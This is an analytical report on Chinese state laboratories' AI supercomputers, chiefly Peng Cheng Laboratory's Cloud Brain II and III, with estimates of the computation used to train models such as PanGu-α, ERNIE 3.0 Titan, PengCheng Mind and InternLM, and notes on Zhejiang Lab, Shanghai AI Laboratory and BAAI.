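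The Kunpengs load and prepare the training data and start the calculations on the Ascends. They contribute almost nothing to the total speed. At 0.49 teraflops each, they add up to about one petaflops, a thousandth of the AI figure. The city's newspaper does not specify the number format for the Kunpeng figure, but it is probably FP64. Gao says that the designers moved from two x86 processors in each server to four Kunpengs for better balance. If the general-purpose processors prepare data too slowly, the accelerators have to wait.

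The eight Ascends in a server exchange data fastest. Servers in the same rack communicate more slowly, through a switch, and racks communicate more slowly still, through a further layer of switches. The laboratory and Huawei added 48 switches and 4,096 optical modules to the upper layers, and raised the main data links from 2 × 25 to 2 × 100 gigabits a second. They also raised what the slides call the convergence ratio from 0.5 to 1.0. When every server sends at full speed, the upper switches can carry half of the data at a ratio of 0.5 and all of it at 1.0. This matters for AI training because all the servers tend to send their results simultaneously at the end of each step.

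The machine also has 64 petabytes of storage, and its first international ranking was for storage speed. In November 2020 Cloud Brain II came first in the IO500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they read and write files, with four times the score of the previous year's winner. It also won a smaller test with ten nodes. Fast storage shortens the pauses to save a model during training, but the IO500 does not measure arithmetic speed, so the result is not evidence that the machine reaches its advertised exaflops.

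MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy, is better evidence. In the June 2021 results that Gao presents, 1,024 Ascends trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes, and 1,024 Nvidia A100s took 0.58. The A100's peak of 312 teraflops is 22% higher than the Ascend's, but the A100s were only about 12% faster, so the Ascends ran slightly closer to their peak speed, at least on this task.

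The largest Ascend entry used only a quarter of the machine, and 1,024 chips were only 2.7 times as fast as 256, so some efficiency had already been lost. Not all of the loss is due to the network, because very large batches also tend to need more passes through the data. The slides also claim first place among 256-chip systems for training the language model BERT, at 2.69 minutes, but they compare this with Nvidia results from an earlier round, and software improves between rounds. Both models are far smaller than a large language model and need much less communication between chips, which limits what the results show about training one.

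### What Huawei gained as builder

Huawei presented the Atlas 900 in September 2019 and almost immediately gained a prominent customer for it through Cloud Brain II. According to the joint announcement, which Shine carried, the project's first phase was a milestone for the Kunpeng computing industry, and the Atlas 900 could train a ResNet image classifier in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record. This publicity was valuable to Huawei, which was trying to sell an alternative to Nvidia.

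The benefit to Huawei's software was probably larger. Programs written for Nvidia chips do not run on Ascends without changes, and few developers had a reason to make them for a new chip. From March 2021, the laboratory's open-source community held events at which developers moved existing models to MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to frameworks such as PyTorch. The laboratory provided the development environment and accommodation. According to Gao, the developers had contributed more than 70 models after three rounds, over 60% of the migrated models in MindSpore's public collection.

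Huawei also used the laboratory's machine to show that its software could train a very large language model, PanGu-α. A Huawei team (Bout, Piontkovskaya and colleagues, 2023) later trained a successor with 1.085 trillion parameters on 329 billion tokens. The successor starts from PanGu-α's parameters and adds experts, so it reuses part of the computation done on the state laboratory's machine.

### PanGu-α

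*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) presented a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters in April 2021, along with versions of 2.6 and 13 billion. The paper describes the computer only as a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910s, which Gao identifies as Cloud Brain II. Credit for the model is less clear. The press mostly treated PanGu-α as Huawei's, Gao's slides label it "Peng Cheng Pangu", and the paper acknowledges Huawei, the laboratory and Peking University.

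The model was far too large for one chip. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 3.3 terabytes of memory, and an Ascend 910 of that generation has 32 gigabytes. Zeng and colleagues divided the work to suit the speed of the links:

- They cut the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and gave each group to one server. Text passes from server to server, as on an assembly line, so a server sends only the output of its last layer to the next.
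- Within each server they split the large matrices of every layer among the eight chips. This takes the most communication, so they kept it on the fastest links.
- One complete copy of the model therefore occupies 16 × 8 = 128 chips. They ran 16 copies on different batches of text, which makes 2,048 chips, and averaged the corrections after each step.

Divided evenly over 128 chips, 3.3 terabytes is about 26 gigabytes each, which leaves little room for the text being processed. The team therefore also spread the optimiser's running averages across the 16 copies, which reduces the requirement to about 8 gigabytes a chip if the division is perfect. They saved more memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which required extra computation.

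The PanGu-α team filtered about 80 terabytes of raw material down to 1.1 terabytes of training text, mostly web pages, followed by e-books. Training never used more than half of Cloud Brain II. Partway through, the team reduced the run from 2,048 chips to 1,024 to free the others for different experiments.

#### How much computation the run took

The number of training tokens is hard to establish. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped at 40 billion, and VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* gives the same figure. Training a model with 207 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens takes about 5.0 × 10^22 operations. Ding and Xiao give 5.83 × 10^22 in a table and 796 petaflop/s-days, or 6.9 × 10^22 operations, in their text. These differences are too small to matter much here.

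The settings in the PanGu-α paper suggest a much longer run. They list 130,000 steps beside the number 2,048 and another 130,000 beside 1,024. If those numbers are the sequences per step, and each sequence has 1,024 tokens, the total is 409 billion tokens, or 5.1 × 10^23 operations, which is ten times the usual figure. The paper's table of data sources does not settle the question, because different rows imply different totals. Based on each source's share of the training mix and the number of passes through it, the web pages imply a total of about 240 billion tokens and the public datasets about 920 billion.

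The lower figure is more plausible. At 5.1 × 10^23 operations, PanGu-α would have used 1.6 times as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-3, and the team, which presented its model as a Chinese answer to GPT-3, would surely have mentioned that. Instead, the team called its models "under-trained" because the error was still falling when training stopped.

The reason they stopped is less clear. Ding and Xiao treat the short run as evidence that limited computing power held some Chinese models back. But 2,048 Ascend chips would finish 5.0 × 10^22 operations in under three days at 40% utilisation, and in only 11 days at 10%, so peak speed is very unlikely to have been the constraint. More likely, the run reached a low share of the peak, lost time to failures on a machine that was only months old, or had to give up machine time to other users.

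The evidence on quality is also limited. On validation text, the largest model had a perplexity of 15.6, against 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version (a lower score means the model predicted the text better). But the team ran its broad set of language tests only on the two smaller models. For the largest, it showed samples and judged roughly 90% of them acceptable. These results don't allow a direct comparison with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained mainly on English text.

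### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

The second large model was a joint project with Baidu, the Chinese search company. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 260 billion parameters and calls it the largest Chinese dense model to date, meaning the largest that doesn't use a mixture of experts. Gao and three colleagues from the laboratory are among the authors.

Only part of the training ran in Shenzhen, on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory. The rest ran on Nvidia V100s at Baidu. The Ascends must have been Cloud Brain II's, since Cloud Brain I had Nvidia chips. How the two sites divided the work is unclear. The best indication of scale is a speed test by Baidu's software team. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports running the 260-billion-parameter model on up to 1,920 of the laboratory's Ascends, or 47% of the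 machine. The main training may have used a different number.

The test also shows what moving a model from Nvidia chips to Ascends involved. Ascends are fast at large 16-bit multiplications of a fixed size, but slow at small ones and at text whose length varies. ERNIE's last layers are much smaller than the rest, so they ran slowly on Ascends. The model was split into stages across servers, and when the work was divided in the way that suited Nvidia's chips, the other Ascends spent much of their time waiting for the slow layers. Ao and colleagues assigned more chips to those layers, which made the model run 2.2 times as fast with only 22% more chips in total. They also converted variable-length inputs to fixed sizes.

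When Ao and colleagues went from 480 Ascend chips to 1,920 and enlarged the batch in proportion, the speed per chip stayed at 91.7% of its earlier level. This is good scaling, but a system can scale well while every chip runs far below its peak. The researchers report that Nvidia V100s reached 45–50% of peak on GPT-type models, but they give no such figure for the Ascends.

The published estimates of ERNIE 3.0 Titan's total computation need some care. Ding and Xiao write that the model would take 28 days on 2,048 V100s, about 3,634 petaflop/s-days, but the paper by Sun and colleagues gives that calculation for GPT-3, as an example of how much computation a large model needs. Ding and Xiao's table gives a much lower figure for Titan, 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which by the usual rule corresponds to only 27 billion tokens.

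The same table gives 2.4 × 10^18 operations for Titan's predecessor, which is certainly wrong. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) reports 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, which imply 2.3 × 10^22 operations, nearly ten thousand times as many. So 4.2 × 10^22 is at best a rough estimate for Titan. If Baidu eventually trained Titan on as many tokens as its predecessor, the total would be 5.9 × 10^23. In December 2021, Sun and colleagues wrote that the model was still in training and that all their results came from an "insufficiently pre-trained" version. They reported that this version already beat earlier models on 68 datasets.

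### How near the front the laboratory stood

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and used 3.14 × 10^23 operations on 300 billion tokens. (VentureBeat gives 499 billion, but this is the size of the dataset, which OpenAI did not use in full.)

| Model | Announced | Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Accelerators | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | Nvidia V100s | 3.14 × 10^23 |
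| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 | 40 (outside reports) | 2,048, later 1,024 Ascend 910s | 5.0 × 10^22 (calculated) |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 | uncertain | Ascend 910s (1,920 in a test) and V100s | 4.2 × 10^22 (Ding and Xiao, doubtful) |

The laboratory caught up with GPT-3 in parameter count within a year, but PanGu-α probably used only about a sixth as much computation. Parameter counts attracted most of the attention in 2021. Ding and Xiao note that the race for size eased only after Google DeepMind's Chinchilla showed in 2022 that more training text may help as much as a larger model. The Chinese training run closest to GPT-3 in computation in 2021 was by the server maker Inspur, which trained the 245-billion-parameter Yuan 1.0 on 2,128 GPUs. It used 4,095 petaflop/s-days, about 12% more than GPT-3.

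Cloud Brain II could also have trained GPT-3. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would have finished the required 3.14 × 10^23 operations in about nine days, or 17 days at 20%. The gap between the laboratory and OpenAI in 2021 therefore came mostly from software, experience and choices about how to use the machine, not from peak speed.

Cloud Brain II was one of the most powerful machines for AI in the world, but not the most powerful. Shenzhen Daily called it the world's largest AI computing platform in September 2020, but Summit's 27,648 V100s already had a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 exaflops, more than three times that of Cloud Brain II. Summit was a general scientific machine, but Microsoft had also announced a computer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, the leading AI developer, four months earlier. If those GPUs were V100s, that computer had a peak of 1.25 exaflops, and Cloud Brain II was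 somewhat smaller.

Within eighteen months of opening, Cloud Brain II had gone from more than enough for a frontier training run to barely enough. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, eight times as many as GPT-3. The same run would have occupied all of Cloud Brain II for 69 days at 40% utilisation, or 138 days at 20%. The laboratory did not expect the machine's successor, Cloud Brain III, before late 2024.

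Some researchers doubted that models like PanGu-α were worth the effort. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, compared such projects to an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper, which takes money and engineering but adds little to science. Maria Antoniak of Cornell told VentureBeat that she saw more value in PanGu-α, mainly in its dataset and its extension of large models to Chinese. PanGu-α is still useful evidence of the laboratory's computing power, because training a 207-billion-parameter model needs thousands of chips to work together for days, and a peak figure in a press release does not prove that they can.

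### Other models and users

The laboratory's 2019 announcement listed computer vision, natural language, self-driving vehicles, transport and health care as planned uses. By 2021, Gao was presenting large models as the main purpose, with a series of five: PanGu and models for images, combinations of images with text or speech, translation, and graph networks. The vision model had versions with up to 5 billion parameters, for uses such as traffic management and public security. The translation version of PanGu used 340 gigabytes of text, of which 300 were in Chinese and the rest in Arabic, Thai, Hindi and Urdu. In the laboratory's own comparison, it scored 20.4 from Chinese to Arabic, and Baidu's system scored 14.6.

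In May 2023 the laboratory released the Nebula System, a cloud service on Cloud Brain II for satellite images and astronomy. It turns raw observations into datasets researchers can use directly, and offers AI methods for analysing them. The laboratory signed agreements with the National Remote Sensing Center of China and Guangzhou University, according to GDToday. The partners also plan to process data for the Square Kilometre Array, an international project to build the world's largest radio telescope. This work is closer to what supercomputing centres traditionally do, but it uses methods that suit the Ascend's low precision.

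Outside developers could also use the machine through iHub, a code-hosting site, and OpenI, an open-source community run by an alliance of Chinese AI organisations. Gao counts more than 26,000 projects and 1,500 contributors on iHub. Most of these people probably never ran a large job, as the site also hosts copies of foreign projects. A national software competition better shows how the laboratory shared its computing power. The laboratory set aside more than 80 petaflops, equal to about 310 Ascend chips or 8% of the machine, for over 5,000 entrants. The average of 16 teraflops each is generous for students, but such uses compete directly with long training runs that need thousands of chips at once.

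City governments were another intended group of users. Many hold data on health, transport and policing that they are reluctant to hand over. Gao proposed that they store it at Cloud Brain and let outside developers run programs on it there. A developer would write and test a program on sample data, then send it to a sealed environment to run on the full set. Only the results, such as a trained model's parameters, would leave, after a review. The slides present this as a plan, with four unnamed cities in a diagram, and do not show that any city had joined.

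### China Computing Net

In 2022 the laboratory began to connect Cloud Brain with computing centres in other cities in a network called China Computing Net. A user submits a job to the network, and its software sends the job to a centre with free chips of a suitable type. This can reduce waste, because one city's machine may stand idle while another's has a queue.

If the network's combined 3,000 petaflops are in 16-bit arithmetic and include Cloud Brain II, that machine makes up 35% of the total. The remaining 1,950 petaflops would then be spread over about 20 centres, averaging just under 100 petaflops, or about 100 H100-equivalents, each. That is roughly the size of Cloud Brain I. A centre of this size can take over many small jobs from Shenzhen, but a run like PanGu-α's, which used 2,048 chips with 524 petaflops, would still need the hub or one of the few larger sites.

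## 2023 to 2026: Cloud Brain III, Zhejiang Lab and other state laboratories

By 2022 Cloud Brain II was barely large enough for a frontier training run. Peng Cheng Laboratory announced a much larger successor, Cloud Brain III, in November 2023, but its first part entered trial operation only in October 2026, more than eighteen months late. Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also worked on large models in these years, but the number of chips they own is much harder to determine.

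### The 16,000 petaflops of Cloud Brain III

Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, presented the plan at an AI forum at Peking University. According to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023), the machine would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, about fifteen times the speed of Cloud Brain II. China Economic Review reported that the laboratory expected to open it around late 2024 or early 2025.

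The announcement did not specify a number format, but 16-bit is the most likely. Caixin wrote of floating-point operations, and the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists two 32-bit formats, two 16-bit formats and INT8, which handles only whole numbers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the press often uses "petaflops" loosely. Shenzhen's plan for computing infrastructure, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, also suggests 16-bit, because it measures AI computing power in FP16.

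On that reading, the full machine would equal

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000 \text{ teraflops}}{989 \text{ teraflops}} \approx 16{,}200 \text{ H100s}$$

If the figure is for INT8, and the chip runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit rate, the machine would equal about 8,100.

If built with Huawei's later Ascend 910C chips, Cloud Brain III would need about 20,500 of them, the equivalent of 53 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs. The SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, joins up to 384 of these chips and reaches up to 300 petaflops, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. That is about 781 teraflops a chip, or 79% of an H100.

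Gao said that the machine would "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. This was a reasonable expectation in November 2023, when Microsoft's Eagle had 14,400 H100s, slightly fewer than the H100 equivalent of Cloud Brain III's planned capacity. But it was out of date by March 2024, when Meta described two clusters with 24,576 H100s each. xAI's Colossus later reached a 16-bit peak more than twelve times Cloud Brain III's planned total.

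The planned 16 exaflops was still very large for Shenzhen, equal to 64% of the 25 exaflops of AI computing power the city wanted by 2025. City planners may well have counted on Cloud Brain III when they set that target, but the target alone doesn't establish this.

### What the laboratory had installed by late 2026

Cloud Brain III's storage came before the rest of the machine. On 30 June 2026 the financial news agency Cailianshe reported in *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* that it had taken first place in both the overall and research lists of the IO500, the storage ranking that Cloud Brain II had led in 2020. Its score was 603,334, well above the previous record. Cailianshe gave the finished machine's speed as 16,000 petaflops, so the planned size had not changed since 2023.

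This result is good evidence that a large storage system was working in mid-2026, but like Cloud Brain II's storage record, it is almost no evidence about AI chips. Cailianshe put the combined bandwidth above 100 terabytes a second. At that speed, saving BaGuaLu's 14.5-trillion-parameter model would take a little over two seconds, instead of nearly four minutes at one terabyte a second. Faster saving would help long training runs once the chips are in place.

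The chips followed in October. The laboratory's project reached 10,000 petaflops in trial operation during a conference in Shenzhen on the 15th and 16th, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). That is 62.5% of the planned total and the latest figure announced for 2026. The item, from a Chinese infrastructure and property news service, describes the new phase as "building while operating".

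| | Announced petaflops | Ascend 910Cs needed | H100-equivalents, if 16-bit | H100-equivalents, if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trial operation, October 2026 | 10,000 | 12,800 | 10,100 | 5,060 |
| Full plan | 16,000 | 20,480 | 16,200 | 8,090 |

The last three columns are calculations, and the chip counts assume 910Cs and a 16-bit figure. 睿思网 described the computing power only as "domestic" and gave no chip type, chip count or number format. Those details matter more in 2026 than they did in 2023 because Huawei scheduled a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, for the first quarter of 2026, with one petaflops in 8-bit floating point. If the laboratory switched to it and counted in that format, 10,000 chips would be enough for the announced 10,000 petaflops. At 16 bits, they would probably run at half that speed.

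Independent measurements would resolve most of this uncertainty. Cloud Brain II had results in MLPerf, which tests actual training, within a year of opening. The public evidence of Cloud Brain III's speed is a rated peak in a second-hand report, so its figure of 10,000 petaflops is less reliable than Cloud Brain II's 1,000.

Peng Cheng Laboratory appears to own the machine. The Shenzhen planning commission's list of major projects for 2026 (深圳市发展和改革委员会, *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*) has separate entries for the Cloud Brain facility and its buildings. The laboratory is solely responsible for the facility and shares responsibility for the building works with a development company for Guangming Science City, a research district in northern Shenzhen. The entries don't identify a legal owner, but a body solely responsible for a research facility normally owns or at least operates it, and either would make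 the machine part of the laboratory's holding.

Shenzhen has a separate city cluster, which reached 14,000 petaflops in March 2026, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. An article about "Shenzhen's domestic AI cluster" could refer to either machine.

### What a supernode changes

睿思网 reported that Cloud Brain III uses a "supernode" architecture to reduce data-transfer bottlenecks. A supernode extends the fast connections inside one server to a much larger group of chips. In Cloud Brain II, the fastest links connected groups of eight Ascend chips, and jobs that needed more chips had to use a slower network between groups. Huawei's SuperPoD puts up to 384 chips on one fast network, and Huawei says they work like a single computer.

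This makes large models easier to divide than on Cloud Brain II, where one copy of PanGu-α took up 16 servers. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as the chips in Cloud Brain II, so a SuperPoD has about 49 terabytes. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training a one-trillion-parameter model would take 16 terabytes, or about a third of a SuperPoD's memory. The rest would be available for the text being processed or for further copies of the model.

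Mixture-of-experts models benefit even more, because most of the traffic between their experts can stay on the fast links. Nearly all the largest Chinese language models since 2024 have used this design. Cloud Brain III probably consists of SuperPoDs or something very close to them, though 睿思网 did not report this.

On paper, the part in trial operation provides 10,000 petaflops at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, it would complete a training run the size of Google's PaLM in about a week, compared with 69 days on all of Cloud Brain II.

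### The cost

Neither the city's project list nor the reports on the machine give a price, but Huawei's hardware prices allow a rough estimate. A 384-chip system costs $8.2 million, according to Lockwood, so 10,000 petaflops would cost about $273 million and the full 16,000 about $437 million.

The actual cost could be higher or lower than this estimate, which leaves out the buildings, the power supply and most of the storage. The storage must be expensive if it holds exabytes of data, as Cailianshe reported. But a buyer of 53 systems can usually negotiate a lower price, and Peng Cheng Laboratory has an unusually close relationship with Huawei. Huawei gained publicity and software from Cloud Brain II and might accept a lower price for the same benefits. Even so, the AI hardware alone would cost more than the whole of Sunway TaihuLight, which cost about $270 million including its building.

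### Why it came late

The delay was partly due to the 910C chip, which was still more than a year from release when Gao announced the machine. Tom's Hardware dates the chip to the first quarter of 2025, and the SuperPoD came out that March. The laboratory could hardly have opened a machine with 20,000 of these chips by early 2025.

The chip's release date does not explain the following year and a half. According to Lockwood, Huawei had deployed more than 300 SuperPoDs by September 2025 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. At full size, the first 300 would contain 115,200 chips, and Cloud Brain III would need fewer than a fifth of those chips.

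A chip shortage may still have contributed. US controls limit Huawei's access to advanced chip manufacturing, and telecom companies and AI developers wanted the same chips. The laboratory may have had to wait behind customers who could pay sooner or use the chips at once. This is an inference, though, and some evidence counts against it. Shenzhen's city cluster added 11,000 petaflops of Chinese hardware in March 2026, seven months before Cloud Brain III opened, and a national laboratory with a long relationship with Huawei should also have been able to get chips if it had somewhere to put them.

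The buildings, which were still on Shenzhen's list of major projects for 2026, are therefore a more likely cause of the later delay. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a 384-chip system draws about 560 kilowatts, so the full Cloud Brain III would need roughly 30 megawatts, twice as much as TaihuLight. An ordinary office or industrial building can't supply that much power or remove the heat without major work. The phrase "building while operating" also fits a site that received its computers in stages, although it could refer to the computers alone.

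Government approval may also have added to the delay. According to Cailianshe, Cloud Brain III is Shenzhen's only entry on the national list of major science facilities for the 14th Five-Year Plan. Such projects usually go through several rounds of review before the government releases most of the money, though no published account connects this process with the delay.

While the laboratory waited, other users of Huawei's chips overtook it. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) reported that companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile had built more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 cards each, and that cumulative shipments of the chips had passed one million. The article covered the Cloud Brain project's first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award in July 2026, which the laboratory shared with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others. It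 also credited the project with guiding the construction of 25 AI computing centres.

These clusters belong to the companies and are not part of the laboratory's holding, but they show how its position had changed. In 2020 Peng Cheng Laboratory had one of the largest Ascend machines in the world. By the summer of 2026 the companies' clusters had at least 100,000 cards in total, about 25 times as many as Cloud Brain II. The newspaper also credited the project with supporting more than half of China's domestically developed large models, but it did not explain how it counted them or what support it meant.

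### The PengCheng Mind models

Because Cloud Brain III opened so late, the laboratory had to train its language models of 2023 to 2025 on the older machine. The main series is PengCheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), which the laboratory introduced in 2023 as a successor to its work on PanGu-α. The largest version has 200 billion parameters, nearly the same as PanGu-α, and the smaller ones have 7 and 33 billion. The laboratory trained the series on Cloud Brain II's Ascend 910s with Huawei's MindSpore software.

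Google DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggest about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 4 trillion tokens for a model with 200 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training would take 4.8 × 10^24 operations. This would take 133 days on all of Cloud Brain II at 40% utilisation, or 265 days at 20%. With one trillion tokens, it would take 33 or 66 days.

Cloud Brain II could therefore just about have trained a 200-billion-parameter model properly, but only if the laboratory gave up most other uses of the machine for months. That would have been a difficult choice, because the laboratory had promised computing power to outside developers, students and city governments. Training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was not feasible. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which would have taken Cloud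 Brain II about 19 months.

A later model in the series, described in *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B* (2025), is much smaller, at 2 billion parameters, and better documented. The researchers released its training data and methods as well as its parameters. One of their methods for getting good results from limited resources was to test samples from each dataset at different quality levels, so that they could compare the datasets and repeat the better material during training. They reported that the model was competitive with the best fully open models of similar size, which are generally weaker than models from companies that keep their data secret.

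The same researchers had to change the model's design to keep FP16 training stable. FP16 cannot store numbers above 65,504, so a larger value inside the network overflows and can ruin the run. Most developers avoid this with BF16, another 16-bit format, which has fewer significant digits but about the same range as 32-bit numbers. The 910C supports BF16, unlike the original Ascend 910, so models trained on the 910C should not need this workaround. Developers could then bring over model designs from Nvidia chips with fewer changes, which may matter to them nearly as much as the extra speed.

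The researchers chose to keep this model small, though Cloud Brain II could have trained a larger one. Training a 2-billion-parameter model even on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which the whole machine could finish in less than a week at 20% utilisation. As with PanGu-α, the laboratory's published runs used much less computation than its hardware could provide.

### Zhejiang Lab's data reactor

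Zhejiang Lab, which the province founded with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, has built its computing mainly for scientific research. *Data reactor meets fusion reactor* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an invited talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop in November 2023, describes the lab's main system, the Intelligent Computing Data Reactor. The system is named by analogy with nuclear fusion because it combines data, algorithms, computing power and scientific knowledge to produce research results.

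The data reactor consists of several clusters, some suited to simulation and others to AI. An operating system called Alkaid manages them and sends each job to suitable hardware. Fusion researchers need this mixture because they simulate plasma, analyse experimental measurements, train neural networks and design control systems for fusion reactors. These tasks run best on different chips, and moving a program from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of work. Alkaid therefore comes with hundreds of ready-made programs and software modules. The laboratory has also built separate platforms on top of Alkaid for materials science, astronomy and genomics.

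Yang and colleagues give no speed or chip count for the data reactor, so the limits on its size are very wide. The talk shows that Zhejiang Lab had several clusters in 2023. The upper limit is the AI computing power of the whole city, which the city government's *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026) puts at 56 exaflops in April 2026, or about 56,600 H100-equivalents if the figure is 16-bit. This total covers every owner in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, so the laboratory's share is probably small.

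Zhejiang Lab's most famous computation ran on the new Sunway, a supercomputer belonging to another institution. In 2021 the laboratory's researchers and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Wuxi supercomputing centre won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for using the machine to simulate a quantum circuit. The simulation took 304 seconds. Google had claimed in 2019 that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task, which its quantum chip did in 200 seconds.

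The quantum circuit simulation reached 4.4 exaflops in mixed precision on 41.9 million cores. This is about 74% of the new Sunway's estimated 16-bit peak, while BaGuaLu reached about 19% on the same type of hardware. Simulating a quantum circuit involves large, regular multiplications that researchers can plan in advance, whereas a mixture-of-experts model like BaGuaLu's requires processors to keep exchanging data. The comparison suggests that most of BaGuaLu's lost speed came from its workload and software. It also shows why a laboratory's achievements are a poor guide to how much computing power it holds.

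### Scientific models built on other developers' work

GeoGPT, Zhejiang Lab's language model for the earth sciences, helps researchers search papers, extract data and draw maps. The laboratory built it by further training existing general models on geoscience material. These included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

This saves a great deal of computation. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 7.8 × 10^24 operations for the 72-billion-parameter version. If the laboratory added 10 billion tokens of geoscience text, the extra training would take 4.3 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth as much, and 64 H100s could finish it in about two days at 40% utilisation. The true number of tokens may be several times higher, but the conclusion would be the same. A laboratory can offer a capable scientific model of this size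 with far less computing power than was needed to train the original.

This approach is sensible for most scientific purposes. Geologists need a model that knows their field, and they gain little if the laboratory repeats work that Alibaba has already done and released for free. But it makes Zhejiang Lab dependent on private companies for the general abilities of its models.

### The computing satellites

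On 14 May 2025 a Long March 2D rocket launched the first twelve satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of Zhejiang Lab and the satellite company ADA Space. The fastest satellites are rated at 744 trillion operations a second, and the twelve together have 5 petaops (5 × 10^15 operations a second). Twelve satellites at the top speed would have about 8.9 petaops, so some must be slower. The satellites exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits a second.

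Makers of small AI chips usually rate them in INT8. Dividing by the H100's INT8 speed gives

$$\frac{5{,}000 \text{ trillion}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}} \approx 2.5 \text{ H100s}$$

The whole group therefore has less computing power than one ordinary AI server with eight H100s. These are rated peaks, and the actual speed in orbit depends on power from the solar panels and how well the satellites get rid of heat. Cooling is harder in a vacuum because there is no air to carry heat away, so the satellites must radiate all of it.

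Training a large model on the satellites would make little sense. If they ran at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic and reached 40% utilisation, a run the size of PanGu-α would take about a year and a half, not counting delays on the laser links. The satellites are instead meant to analyse data in orbit. An imaging satellite collects far more data than it can send while passing over a ground station, but with an AI model on board it can detect a flood or fire and send a short message. The satellites carry an 8-billion-parameter model for this kind of work.

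Zhejiang Lab's long-term goal for the constellation is 1,000 petaops. By the same conversion, that would equal about 505 H100s, or half of Cloud Brain II.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 with the city's support. It has trained larger language models than Zhejiang Lab, often with the private AI company SenseTime. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, was also the laboratory's first director.

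Their best-known joint project was *InternLM* (2023), a language model with 104 billion parameters, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 1.0 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as for GPT-3 and about twenty times as many as for PanGu-α. In the developers' own tests, the model beat ChatGPT on several collections of exam questions but trailed GPT-4. This was good progress for a state laboratory, although GPT-4 had used about twenty times as much computation.

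Later models were smaller but better trained. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with up to 20 billion parameters, trained on between 2.0 and 2.6 trillion tokens. Training the largest therefore took at most 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The report also says that the team's training software reached 53% utilisation with a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, compared with about 36% for DeepSpeed, a widely used alternative from Microsoft. At 53% utilisation, 1,024 Nvidia A100s could repeat the 2023 InternLM run in a little over two months.

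In 2025 the laboratory turned to science with Intern-S1, a mixture-of-experts model with 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active for each token. Like Zhejiang Lab, the laboratory started from an Alibaba model, Qwen3, but it added much more training, using 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific fields. This took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what Alibaba used to train the base model. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 did better than leading commercial models on some specialised tasks, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule and predicting whether a crystal is stable.

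The reports on these models do not make clear who owned the GPUs. SenseTime is a plausible supplier for the first InternLM, since it opened a large data centre in Shanghai in 2022 and had about 27,000 GPUs by the spring of 2023. The laboratory may also own machines. The test on 1,024 GPUs shows only that its researchers could use that many at once. If those 1,024 GPUs were A100s or similar chips, they equalled about 320 H100s.

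### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was founded in 2018 and is backed by the science ministry and the Beijing government. It became known abroad in June 2021 for WuDao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. As with BaGuaLu, the parameter count better indicates how much memory the model needed than how much training it received. For the project, BAAI developed FastMoE, software that could run on both ordinary GPUs and a Sunway supercomputer.

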